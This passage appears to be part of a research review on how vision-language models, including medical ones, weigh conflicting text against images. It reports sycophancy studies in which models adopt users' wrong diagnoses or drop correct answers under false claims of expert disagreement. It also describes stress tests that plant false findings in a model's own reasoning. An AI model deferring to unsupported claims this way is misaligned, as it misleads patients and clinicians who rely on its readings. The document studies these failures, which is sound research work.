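On either reading, following the text could be a sensible policy for ordinary records. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the image. If those errors are independent, the text will be right in about 71% of the cases where the two disagree. The policy fails in this experiment because the conflicting text always belongs to someone else. The prompt also required a yes or no answer, so a model that detected the mismatch could not report it.

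Even a sensible default of trusting the text should give way to a clear instruction, so the models are harder to defend when they ignore one. Restrepo and colleagues told the models to prioritise the image over the report, and the results hardly changed. If GPT-5 had followed this instruction, it should have scored about 0.67 with opposing text, as it did with the image alone.

GPT-5 was much less affected by text about other scans. In a separate experiment, the researchers added up to five invented reports of earlier examinations, such as a brain MRI and a knee X-ray. These reports were normal when the current chest X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, while that of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, fell from 0.79 to 0.66. At least for GPT-5, text had little influence unless it appeared relevant to the current image, as in the experiments with Wikipedia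 passages.

### Agreeing with a person

Text can change a model's answer for two reasons. The model may treat the text as evidence about the image, or it may agree with an opinion because a user holds it, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy is an unlikely explanation for Deng and colleagues' results, because the passages they used had no named speaker and came with a warning.

In *EchoBench*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 2,122 multiple-choice questions about medical images and added a wrong opinion from a patient, a medical student or a physician. For instance, a patient might have found the diagnosis online, or a student might have heard it from a professor. The sycophancy rate, the share of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong answer, was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59% for GPT-4.1 and 99% for LLaVA-Med, three of the 24 models tested.

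These rates include questions on which the model would have chosen that wrong answer anyway. The share of answers that changed when the opinion appeared measures the opinion's influence better, and it was lower, at 37%, 51% and 71% respectively. Yuan and colleagues also kept only the prompts that had produced agreement in preliminary trials, so a typical conversation might produce less agreement.

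The researchers conclude that models are especially susceptible to authority, but GPT-4.1's results only partly fit this. It adopted 67% of the wrong answers that students attributed to an authority figure, but it adopted fewer from overconfident physicians (50%) than from patients who had searched online (63%). The prompts differed in both wording and speaker, so it is hard to tell which caused these differences.

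An instruction to check every claim against the image lowered GPT-4.1's sycophancy rate from 59% to 35%. Instructions had much smaller effects on Qwen2-VL-7B and in the experiments with conflicting reports. One possible reason is that a model can discount a user's opinion more easily than a written finding, but the studies also used different models and instructions.

Simple obedience doesn't explain the results either. In another test, Yuan and colleagues told the models the correct answer after they had made a mistake. GPT-4.1 corrected only 17% of its errors, although it had accepted most of the wrong opinions in the main test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had accepted fewer wrong opinions, corrected 91%. The timing may matter, because in this test the model had already given an answer.

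Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, also challenged models after they had answered, but with false corrections. They tested six models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on radiology and pathology questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they told it in separate conversations that a senior radiologist disagreed, that a panel of five radiologists had unanimously reached another conclusion, or that the latest guidelines supported a different answer. Each challenge named a wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned its correct answer every time. On VQA-RAD, MedGemma kept its answer in under 3% of the challenges, and IDEFICS2, the most resistant model, did so in 30%.

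Aranya and Desai argue that there is a tradeoff between grounding and resistance to pressure, because the models with the best grounding scores were often the most sycophantic. Their grounding score compares the model's raw scores for each possible next token, called logits, under light and heavy blur:

H(softmax(1.5 · ℓ_light − 0.5 · ℓ_heavy))

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The subtraction emphasises what the clearer image contributes, and a low result counts as good grounding. The sycophancy score counts the answers a model abandoned, each weighted by the model's original confidence in it. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.53.

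The evidence for a general tradeoff is weak. The 18 combinations come from only six models, and when Aranya and Desai averaged over the datasets, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. Some of the correlation may also arise because both scores depend on the model's confidence. A confident model tends to have low entropy, which improves its grounding score, and each answer it abandons counts for more in the sycophancy score. Low entropy does not establish that an answer depends on the image, since a model can be confident for other reasons.

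LLaVA-1.5 is one exception to the pattern. It had the worst grounding score on VQA-RAD but still gave way to more than 99% of the challenges. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) concludes that the stability of a medical model's verdict and its visual grounding are independent, rather than traded off against each other.

Deference is also hard to separate from trust when the speaker is an expert. A senior radiologist is right far more often than a small model, so a report of the radiologist's opinion is evidence, and a model that never changed its answer would also be dangerous. Aranya and Desai suggest that a challenged model should check the image again and change its answer only if the image supports the change. To isolate the speaker's influence, an experiment would have to keep the text identical and change only its stated source.

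## Does removing the image make a model follow supplied reasoning more?

Bhowal and Mahanta gave LLaVA-Med and MedGemma altered copies of the models' own reasoning about images from VQA-RAD. They varied the stated source of this text without changing its wording, and in a separate condition they replaced the image with a grey canvas. Both models followed the altered reasoning more often when the image was replaced. The increase was large for MedGemma and barely detectable for LLaVA-Med. Because the experiment lacks some controls, part of the increase may not be due to reliance on the text.

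### One edited detail

The experiment begins with a question about an image and a prompt to reason step by step from the image alone before answering. On closed questions, MedGemma's reasoning averaged about 30 words and LLaVA-Med's about 11, so LLaVA-Med's reasoning was often no more than a sentence, such as a remark that the heart looks enlarged.

GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then changes one clinical detail in that text. The detail may be the diagnosis or a finding's presence, side of the body, location, size, severity or density. GPT-4o-mini also provides the implied answer, which is the answer a reader would give from the edited text alone. Suppose the question is "Is the heart enlarged?" and the model wrote that the heart appears enlarged and answered Yes. GPT-4o-mini would change the text to say that the heart appears normal in size, and the implied answer would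 be No.

An item counts only if the implied answer differs from the model's baseline answer. That left 463 of 515 closed questions for LLaVA-Med and 388 of 521 for MedGemma. The researchers record both flips, where the answer leaves the baseline, and adoptions, where it moves to the implied answer. These are the same on yes-or-no questions but can differ on the 57 closed questions in LLaVA-Med's sample that offer named options, such as "hyperintense or hypointense".

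The edits may be less surgical than this description suggests. GPT-4o-mini made each change, certified that it was the only one and named the implied answer, and no radiologist checked its work. Bhowal and Mahanta also wanted the two versions to overlap by less than 75%, where

overlap = distinct words in both versions / distinct words in either version

Replacing one word in a text of n distinct words gives an overlap of (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is below the 75% limit only if n is less than seven. The limit was therefore a poor fit for one-word edits and favoured edits that rewrote more of the text, so some of the accepted edits may have changed the text's emphasis as well as the fact. After three failed attempts, the researchers kept the version with the least overlap. MedGemma's edits averaged 86% overlap, so at least two-fifths of them must have exceeded the limit.

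### Six conditions

The first of two delivery methods presents the edited text to the model as labelled evidence. The prompt contains the image, the question and a line beginning "Evidence:", and asks for a one-word answer. It usually also includes what the researchers call the trust instruction, "Base your answer ONLY on the Evidence text below". The last two columns give the flip rate for each condition.

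| Image | Text given as evidence | Trust instruction | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | No | 10.5% | 18.0% |
| Original | Own reasoning, unedited | Yes | Baseline | Baseline |
| Original | Own reasoning, reworded | Yes | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Original | Own reasoning, edited | Yes | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| Grey canvas | Own reasoning, edited | Yes | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| Original | Own reasoning, edited | No | 38.0% | 46.9% |

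The first row gives the share of answers that changed just because the model was given its own reasoning as text. This also lowered MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, from 80.8% when it first reasoned from the image to 71.8% when it was given that reasoning as evidence. The reasoning apparently left out useful information from the image.

Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical fact flipped very few answers, so the edited facts must account for most of the flips in the fourth row.

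### The effect of the grey canvas

For LLaVA-Med, replacing the image raised the flip rate from 36.3% (95% confidence interval 32.0–40.4) to 38.7% (34.1–42.8). For MedGemma, it rose from 55.9% (50.8–60.8) to 68.3% (63.7–72.9). Comparing results for the same item with the original and replaced images gives a more precise estimate of the increase, which was 2.4 percentage points for LLaVA-Med (0.4–4.3) and 12.4 for MedGemma (9.0–16.0).

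Replacing the image with a grey canvas raised the number of flipped answers from 168 to 179 for LLaVA-Med and from 217 to 265 for MedGemma. These are net increases of 11 and 48, since some answers flipped only with the original image. Bhowal and Mahanta test the differences with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the items that flip in one condition and not in the other. Their p-values imply that 52 of MedGemma's answers flipped only with the grey canvas and 4 only with the original image. For LLaVA-Med, the split must have been 16 and 5 or 17 and 6.

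The difference for MedGemma is statistically secure, with a p-value of about one in a hundred billion. The paper states that every effect it claims survives a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. LLaVA-Med's p-value of 0.03 would fail that correction even with only two comparisons, where the threshold is 0.025, and the paper reports many more than two.

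LLaVA-Med's increase is also small by another comparison. Deleting the trust instruction while keeping the image produced a net increase of 8 flips, which the researchers treat as no effect. The increase they count as a finding differs from that by only three answers.

The researchers also count a LLaVA-Med reply as a flip if it contains neither "yes" nor "no", so a reply that the image is blank would look like movement towards the text. With the original image, 14 of the 168 flips did not reach the implied answer, nearly all of them on questions with named options. The researchers report that leaving out such questions changed no rate by more than 1.6 points and did not change any conclusion, but they do not give an adoption rate for the grey canvas.

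### An image the models had orders to ignore

The grey-canvas prompt almost certainly kept the trust instruction, though the paper does not say so explicitly. The researchers describe only the last condition as dropping the instruction, and they subtract the two flip rates as if only the image had changed.

A model that completely followed the instruction to ignore the image would give the same answers after the image was replaced. MedGemma's extra 48 flips therefore show that the original image had been influencing its answers despite the instruction. They don't measure how much more a model relies on text when it is allowed to use both sources, which is probably more important because few hospitals would tell a model to disregard the scan.

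MedGemma's flip rate was 46.9% with the image present and no instruction. If the grey-canvas rate stayed at 68.3% without the instruction, removing the image would add 21 points instead of 12. But that rate might also fall, since MedGemma partly obeys the instruction. The experiment didn't test edited text with a grey canvas and no instruction, so the size of the effect in ordinary use remains unknown.

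A more serious gap is the lack of a condition that pairs a grey canvas with unedited reasoning. Suppose MedGemma's prior on the heart question is No, but its baseline answer is Yes because the X-ray shows an enlarged heart. If it answers No when given the edited text and the grey canvas, it may have followed the text, or it may have returned to its prior without the X-ray. Every edit implies the opposite of the baseline answer, so any change from that answer looks as if the model followed the edit.

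To find out whether text reliance grew, one would calculate

change in text reliance = [F(edited, grey) − F(unedited, grey)] − [F(edited, image) − F(unedited, image)]

where F is the flip rate. The last term is zero, because the answer with the image and the unedited text is the baseline. If x stands for the unmeasured F(unedited, grey), the change is 12.4 − x points for MedGemma and 2.4 − x for LLaVA-Med. Since x cannot be negative, the published increases are upper limits on the change under this prompt.

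For MedGemma, x is probably well below 12.4, because in the missing condition the text would support the baseline answer and the prompt would include an instruction to follow that text. LLaVA-Med has much less margin, since a dozen answers that changed with the unedited text would cancel its increase.

Blank images do affect a model's answers. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model had to judge whether an image supports a written statement. When the image was entirely black, the model often answered "supported" and invented evidence, in one case describing a person standing at a sink washing dishes. Accuracy was at chance. The model may have built a scene from the statement, or it may default to "supported" and then write a justification. As in the grey-canvas condition, we can't tell which from the answer alone.

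### Putting words in the model's mouth

The second way to deliver the edited text is called prefix-forcing. The researchers write the text into the model's own turn, between the markers that open and close its reasoning, and then open the answer for the model to complete. Because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, it has no built-in record of which earlier tokens it generated and which someone inserted.

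LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the text on 33.3% of items when the text was labelled as evidence and on 73.5% when it replaced the model's own reasoning. For MedGemma, the rates were 55.9% and 61.6%. Among items that qualified under both conditions, the rate was higher when the text replaced the model's reasoning, by 39.8 points (35.2–44.6) for LLaVA-Med and 4.9 points (0.3–9.3) for MedGemma.

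Bhowal and Mahanta attribute the gap to position, but the instructions also differ. Prefix-forcing reuses the opening prompt, which tells the model to reason only from the image, while the evidence prompt tells it to use only the text. LLaVA-Med still followed the text far more under prefix-forcing, which makes the role of position more striking. However, the format was also unusual for LLaVA-Med, which had not put its reasoning between markers when asked to.

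They also conclude that labelled evidence gives a lower bound on how much a model uses its reasoning, but this does not hold for all models. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) placed a false statement either at the start of a model's reasoning or in the user's prompt. They tested ten open models on photographs that the models could describe correctly when no false statement was added. Moving the statement from the reasoning to the prompt raised Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy from 17% to 64% and ERNIE-4.5-VL's from 15% to 62%, but lowered Gemma-4-26B's from 84% to 37%.

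The position of the false statement in that study also affected whether the model could reason further. A model with the statement in its reasoning could keep thinking and correct itself, but the prompt version came with an empty reasoning section. Gemma-4-26B may have done worse with the prompt version partly because it couldn't check the statement. LLaVA-Med and MedGemma couldn't check under prefix-forcing either, which probably raised the share of edits they adopted.

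False text can mislead a model even when it has the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had received extra training in reasoning about images. Misleading captions and misleading openings to the reasoning both lowered accuracy substantially. Adding a few words of doubt, such as "but I could be wrong" after a caption, recovered some of the lost accuracy. Some models gave the right answer even though their written reasoning supported the wrong one, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model noticed the text was false.

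### Source labels and the left-right problem

To compare sources, Bhowal and Mahanta dropped the trust instruction and put four different labels in front of the edited text. They kept the image throughout.

| Label | LLaVA-Med flip rate | MedGemma flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence:" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note:" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note:" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
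| "Your own earlier finding:" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

MedGemma followed the senior radiologist slightly more often than the student. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because 15 answers moved in that direction and one in the other. LLaVA-Med followed the two almost equally often.

Replacing the "Evidence" label with the one that attributes the text to a senior radiologist lowered LLaVA-Med's flip rate by 11.2 points, more than half of the 19.7-point spread. The figures therefore don't support the researchers' claim that the whole spread comes from the label that presents the text as the model's own finding. LLaVA-Med may respond to the word "Evidence" itself, or discount any text that has a named source. Telling LLaVA-Med the text is its own clearly has nearly the opposite effect to inserting the text as its own, since it adopted 16.0% of the implied answers when told and 73.5% when the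 text was inserted.

The kind of edit also mattered. With labelled evidence, LLaVA-Med adopted 42% of the edits that added or removed a finding, and MedGemma adopted 72%. Of the edits that swapped left and right, LLaVA-Med adopted 1 of 29 and MedGemma 10 of 38. Prefix-forcing raised these to 5 of 29 and 18 of 38. This weakness deserves attention because a swapped side can lead a surgeon to the wrong part of the body, although here the models were failing to follow a false statement.

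The paper describes left-right edits as the ones models followed least in every test, but this is true in only three of the four. The exception is MedGemma under prefix-forcing, which followed changes of density (38.5%) and location (42.1%) less often than changes of side (47.4%). The weakness on left-right edits may also be partly due to the questions. An edit that removes a finding usually settles a yes-or-no question, while a change of side matters only if the model compares it with a side named in the question. With so few items, the experiment cannot show whether the models represent left and right poorly or just skip that comparison.

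### Why LLaVA-Med kept most of its answers

Even when LLaVA-Med received a grey canvas instead of the image and an instruction to use only the supplied text, which supported a different answer, it still gave its baseline answer on 284 of 463 items (61%). MedGemma did so on 123 of 388 (32%).

LLaVA-Med's small increase in flips suggests that the image had kept few of its answers from following the edited text, since removing it would otherwise have caused more flips. With the original image, 295 of LLaVA-Med's answers did not flip after the edit, and the grey canvas flipped only 16 or 17 of those (under 6%). For MedGemma, it flipped 52 of 171 (30%). Bhowal and Mahanta interpret the small increase as a sign that LLaVA-Med retains more of its vision when text is present, but the image was gone, so it could not have kept the other 284 answers from flipping.

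A milder version of the researchers' interpretation could still be true. If the image and the model's prior both supported the baseline answer, either could have been enough to produce it, so removing the image would change nothing even if the model had used the image before. Asking each question with a grey canvas and no reasoning text would reveal the prior, but the experiment doesn't include that condition.

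Other evidence makes it more likely that LLaVA-Med made little use of the images to begin with. It answered 57.2% of the yes-or-no questions correctly from the image, on a dataset where always giving the same answer would score about 50%. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) tested the same version of LLaVA-Med on CT and MRI scans, with no supplied reasoning. On yes-or-no questions about disease, it was right 41.8% of the time when the correct answer was yes and 66.6% when it was no. If all its replies were yes or no, it said "yes" to 33.4% of the questions where the disease was absent, only 8.4 points less often than where it was present.

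LLaVA-Med does get some information from images, however. On the same benchmark's anatomy questions, it was right 89.9% of the time when the answer was yes and 55.3% when the answer was no, so it said "yes" 45 points more often when the body part in the question was correct. It seems able to tell a brain from a knee but not to detect much disease, and VQA-RAD includes questions about both.

The prior is the obvious possible explanation for why the 284 answers didn't change. The text could also explain it, because an edit leaves the rest of the reasoning intact, and the rest may still favour the baseline answer. LLaVA-Med adopted only 20% of the edits that did something other than add or remove a finding. Weak edits can't be the main explanation, because most of the edits changed its answer when they replaced its own reasoning. LLaVA-Med may make poor use of a block of text in the prompt,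 despite the instruction. A model can therefore keep its answer for reasons unrelated to the image.

### Other experiments that remove the image

This experiment appears to have no published replication and no public code. It covers one dataset and two small models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, with about 7 billion and 4 billion parameters. LLaVA-Med ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, which may have changed its behaviour. The two models answered different samples of questions, with 216 closed questions in common. The researchers never removed the image under prefix-forcing, the delivery method that affected LLaVA-Med most, so the image's effect under that method is unknown.

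Two other studies combine supplied text with image removal, and each fills a gap. In the chest X-ray experiment by Restrepo and colleagues, which had no instruction to ignore the image, MedGemma sided with the text in 72% of conflicts, and its agreement with the text rose to 81% when there was no X-ray. Because the normal and abnormal cases were balanced, a model that fell back on a fixed answer would agree with only half of the texts. A simple shift to the prior cannot explain this increase, which makes it better evidence than the grey canvas that MedGemma follows text more when the image is gone. (It concerns patients' records, though, and not the model's own reasoning.)

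A small increase can mean either that a model cannot read the image or that it gives the image little weight when text is present, and the other models in that study show both cases. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose relative of LLaVA-Med, agreed with the text in 78% of cases both with an opposing X-ray and with no X-ray. It scored 50% from the X-ray alone, which is chance, so it had no visual reading for the text to override. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the text rose only from 82% to 83% when the X-ray was removed, but it scored 68% from the X-ray alone. GPT-5's results were nearly the same. Both of these models could read the images to some extent but gave them almost no weight once text was present. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on VQA-RAD puts it closer to LLaVA-1.5.

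The closest match to the use of a model's own reasoning comes from Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*. They started with 800 pairs of similar images, mostly diagrams for mathematics problems, in which both images go with the same question but have different answers. A model reasoned about one image, and the researchers then gave it that reasoning together with the other image, or with no image. The reasoning was coherent but out of date, and nobody had to edit it. They tested 16 models, of which three give an idea of the range:

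| Model | Outdated answer, no image | Outdated answer, current image | Correct answer, current image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 53.3% | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Instruct | 97.2% | 39.8% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 92.7% | 4.4% | 88.0% |

Removing the image raised the share of outdated answers by 46 to 88 points in these models, far more than the 2 points for LLaVA-Med and 12 for MedGemma. Much of the difference comes from how the items were selected. Fan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model had answered correctly from each image, so the image could determine the answer to every item. Bhowal and Mahanta included questions that their models could not answer from the image, and the image had little influence on those answers to begin with.

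The prior is also a less likely explanation here. A model with no image might say "no" to a question about the heart for many reasons, but it is unlikely to give the same wrong answer to a geometry problem as the text does unless it took the answer from the text. However, when the current image was restored, Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking usually gave neither the outdated answer nor the correct one, so it followed the text less but still didn't read the image well.

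Fan and colleagues then tested which part of the reasoning the models followed. With the current image in place, they deleted the evidence (sentences containing observations, quantities and deductions) and compared this with deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting the evidence lowered the rate of outdated answers by 63 points more, averaged over the 16 models, and raised the rate of correct ones by 44 points more. Deleting only the stated conclusion affected the models' preferred answer much less. The models were mostly working from the facts in the old reasoning rather than copying its conclusion. This fits the success of edits to a single clinical fact, especially edits to whether a finding is present.

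The amount of earlier reasoning kept in the input also matters. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) swapped the image partway through a model's reasoning and varied how much of the earlier reasoning stayed in the input, from none to all of it. Accuracy on the new image fell as more reasoning was kept, most sharply in models trained to reason at length. The software processed the new image from scratch each time, so the old image could influence the answer only through the reasoning that was kept.

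## Why does text gain influence as the image gets worse?

Removing the image usually raises the share of answers that match the supplied text. The model may give text more weight when it has no picture, or it may give text the same weight as before but no longer have conflicting evidence from the image. A flip rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but psychologists faced the same problem when studying the human senses, and their method also works on models.

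### Sight and touch

A person who looks at an object while holding it gets two estimates of its size. In early experiments, people who grasped a square while viewing it through a lens that made it look rectangular mostly perceived a rectangle, which suggested that sight dominates. But touch can also dominate. *Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* describes an experiment by Heller in which sight contributed less when stained glass blurred the view.

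Ernst and Banks (2002) accounted for both results with a single rule of cue combination, where a cue is any source of information about a quantity. If Ŝ_V is the estimate from sight and Ŝ_H the estimate from touch, the combined estimate is

Ŝ = w_V · Ŝ_V + w_H · Ŝ_H

w_V = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²)

and the weight for touch is 1 − w_V. The variance σ² measures how much a sense's estimates scatter when the object stays the same, so the steadier sense gets the larger weight. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* derives the same kind of weights from Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the errors of the two senses are independent and bell-shaped and that no value is likelier than another beforehand.

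Ernst and Banks first measured how well people could judge the height of a ridge, about 55 millimetres high, by touch alone and by sight alone. People could detect a difference of about 8.5% of the height by touch, 4% by sight with a clear view, and 20% by sight with the heaviest visual noise. With these thresholds, the formula gives sight a weight of 0.82 when the view is clear and 0.15 when it is noisiest. People then saw and felt a ridge at the same time, without knowing that the two heights could differ by up to 6 millimetres. As the noise increased, the perceived height moved from the seen height towards the felt one, by close to the predicted amounts.

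The noise level changed at random between trials and each ridge appeared for only a second, so the adjustment had to happen within one look. Ernst and Banks point out that the brain may not need to calculate any weights to make it. A clear view would make the neurons for one height respond strongly and the others weakly, while a noisy view would spread the response over many heights. Multiplying that pattern by the one from touch gives a peak close to whichever pattern is sharper, so touch would gain influence simply because the visual evidence is weaker.

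In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) compared this rule with two simpler ones: relying on the better cue alone and taking a plain average. They concluded that people combine two touch cues optimally when judging the size of a disk.

### From heights to answers

A model can add up the evidence for "yes" and for "no", although it can't average the two answers as a person averages two heights. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether models add up evidence in this way. They assembled 2,765 questions, each with an image that supports one answer and a passage that supports another. The images are scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes, and most of the passages come from the corrupted texts that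 Deng and colleagues wrote. In one example, the photograph shows a blue sky and the passage describes it as overcast and gray.

They separately blurred the images, which were about 525 pixels across, and replaced words in the passages with random ones. Each change had six levels, from no blur to a blur of 32 pixels and from 0% to 100% of the words replaced. Combining the levels gave 36 versions of every question, which four fairly small open models answered: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

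Let a_T be the answer that the passage t supports, a_V the answer that the image v supports, and q the question. The researchers measured the model's preference as the logarithm of the odds between the two answers:

s_J = log [ P(a_T | t, v, q) / P(a_V | t, v, q) ]

A positive score s_J favours the text's answer, and a negative score favours the image's. Between these two answers, the text's has probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s_J)).

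Blur usually shifted the scores gradually towards the text, and word noise usually shifted them gradually towards the image. The exception was Qwen3.5-4B on scanned documents, where a blur of just 2 pixels switched its average preference from the image to the text, probably because small print quickly becomes illegible.

To explain the scores, Barua and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, which splits the log-odds into two terms:

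s_J = log [ P(t, v | a_T, q) / P(t, v | a_V, q) ] + log [ P(a_T | q) / P(a_V | q) ]

The left-hand term compares how well the two answers explain the passage and the image together. The right-hand term, π_0, is the model's prior between the two answers.

They then assume that the model treats the passage and the image as independent once the answer is fixed. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add, and the left-hand term divides into evidence from the text and evidence from the image (leaving out q for brevity):

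e_T = log [ P(t | a_T) / P(t | a_V) ]

e_V = log [ P(v | a_T) / P(v | a_V) ]

s_J = e_T + e_V + π_0

Since the image supports a_V, e_V is normally negative.

Both kinds of evidence have to be worked out from simpler prompts because neither is directly observable. If the model receives the question and the passage without the image, its log-odds are s_T = e_T + π_0. Subtracting π_0, the log-odds when the model receives only the question, leaves e_T. The same steps with the image and no passage give e_V.

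The last step allows for bias. A model may give one source more or less influence when both are present than it has alone, so each gets a weight:

s_J = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π_0

A weight of 1 means that a source shifts the log-odds by the same amount when combined with another source as it does alone. For a given model and dataset, the weights are the same at every level of blur, and only the evidence changes from one input to the next.

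### The same weights with a worse image

Suppose a scan shows fluid around the lung, a note says there is none, and the model is asked, "Is there fluid?" With both weights set to 1 and a prior of zero, the note contributes +2 towards "no" and a sharp scan contributes −3. The total is −1, so the probability of "no" is 0.27. If blur reduces the scan's contribution to −0.5, the total becomes +1.5 and the probability rises to 0.82. If the scan is missing, the total is +2 and the probability is 0.88. The probability of "no" rises only because the scan contributes less, since the note's contribution and both weights stay the same.

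The same sums show what happens to text reliance. Suppose a second version of the note says that there is fluid, and contributes −2.

| Scan | Evidence from scan | Probability of "no", note denies fluid | Probability of "no", note reports fluid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | −3 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Blurred | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Missing | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Changing the note shifts the log-odds by 4 in every row. But when the scan is clear, the model answers "yes" whichever note it gets, and when the scan is missing, its answer depends on the note. Text reliance can therefore almost triple without any change in how the model treats text.

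Removing an image can also have little effect if the image contributed little to begin with, which is a likely reason so few of LLaVA-Med's answers changed when a grey canvas replaced the scan. The effect can also be small if the text far outweighs the image. With a note at +6 and a scan at −1, "no" already has a probability of 0.993, and removing the scan raises it only to 0.998.

In this scheme, omitting the image sets e_V to zero because the image-only prompt becomes the question-only prompt. A blank canvas can leave e_V nonzero because a model may mistake it for a clear scan.

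### How well the rule predicts

Barua and colleagues estimated the two weights from the 11 conditions in which they degraded at most one source. They then predicted the scores on new questions in the other 25 conditions, where both sources were degraded. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the scores that a rule accounts for, averaged over the three kinds of image.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
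|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the more decisive source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Also let each source change the other's weight | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Also fit a weight for the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The rule with fitted weights clearly beat the two simpler rules, and the more complicated rules hardly improved on it. The fourth row is most relevant to why text gains influence, because its rule lets the strength of one source alter the weight of the other. If a poor image made a model give more weight to text, this should have helped, but it added at most 0.001.

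The researchers also conclude that models blend the two sources rather than picking the more decisive one. The table supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the weighted sum has adjustable weights and the picking rule has none. The fairer comparison is with an unweighted sum, which beats picking by only 0.03 for two of the models. On the real-world scenes, picking even had a slightly higher R² for three of the four models, although adding was better throughout on a second measure that compares probabilities. A random forest provides better evidence for blending. This flexible method could have learned the picking rule if the models followed it, but it improved on the weighted sum by at most 0.015.

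In a harder test, the researchers weakened the sources in new ways. They blacked out a growing share of the image's pixels at random until the whole image was black, and they had a language model rewrite each passage to support its answer less and less while staying fluent. In one series, a skier's brand name is "clearly visible", then faintly visible, then reduced to partial lettering, then described only as a well-known French brand, and finally absent. Weights from the experiments with blur and word noise predicted the new scores almost as well as weights fitted to the new data, with R² at most 0.021 lower. The ratio of the two weights changed by less than 10% in every case.

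The weights are stable when the quality of the input changes, but they depend on the task. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text about the same weight as images on scanned documents (a ratio of 1.06) and considerably more on photographs (1.45).

### Following the text while weighting the image more

A model can give images more weight than text and still follow the text. Suppose β_T is 0.8 and β_V is 1.2, and the evidence is +4 from the text and −2 from the image. The weighted contributions are +3.2 and −2.4, so the total is +0.8 and the text's answer has a probability of 0.69.

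Qwen3.5-4B behaved much like this. Its weights favoured the image on all three kinds of picture, but the text supplied more evidence. These are its averages with an undamaged image and passage:

| Images | Text evidence | After weighting | Image evidence | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | +4.4 | +2.4 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| Everyday photographs | +6.1 | +2.6 | −3.0 | −2.3 |
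| Real-world scenes | +4.8 | +2.3 | −1.7 | −1.2 |

In every combination of model and dataset, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence, partly because in these questions a passage states its answer while a model has to interpret an image. The heavier weight on the image was just enough to cancel the text's advantage on documents, but on real-world scenes the model still leaned clearly towards the text.

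GLM-4.6V-Flash also weighted images more heavily, while Gemma3-4B weighted images and text about equally or slightly favoured text. The larger version of Qwen3.5 had about the same balance as the smaller one, but the larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 gave images more relative weight than the smaller ones did. The ratio of text weight to image weight was 0.96 to 1.27 for Gemma3-4B and 0.80 to 0.90 for Gemma3-12B.

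Barua and colleagues therefore argue that the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues described is largely a result of stronger text evidence, which the weights can amplify or offset. This analysis improves on counting how often a model follows the text, but it leaves open whether the model relies on text too much. The quantity e_T measures how much a passage alone sways the model, not how strong the passage really is as evidence. A model that was swayed by any written claim would have a large e_T and could still have perfectly balanced weights. Whether +6 is too much for an unsourced sentence depends on how often such sentences are wrong, which the experiment did not measure.

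The scores are also an indirect measure of what a user would get. They come from the average log-probability per token of two fixed answers, which only approximates true odds. When the researchers let the models reason before choosing between the same two answers, the choice matched the sign of the score in 75–82% of cases overall and in 63–69% of the cases with the weakest scores. These figures exclude the 20–25% of cases in which the choice changed when the answer labels were swapped. The prior also fits less well, since for Qwen3.5-4B it had only about half to two-thirds of the weight that Bayes' rule requires.

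### Relative uncertainty and the balance point

*When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found the same gradual shift by measuring uncertainty. It tested six models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families on the colours of shapes. The pictures ranged from one large shape to a small, partly hidden one among 70 others. The conflicting text ranged from a plain statement ("The square is blue") to one that required an inference (the square is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings).

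They measured a model's uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) · log p(y)

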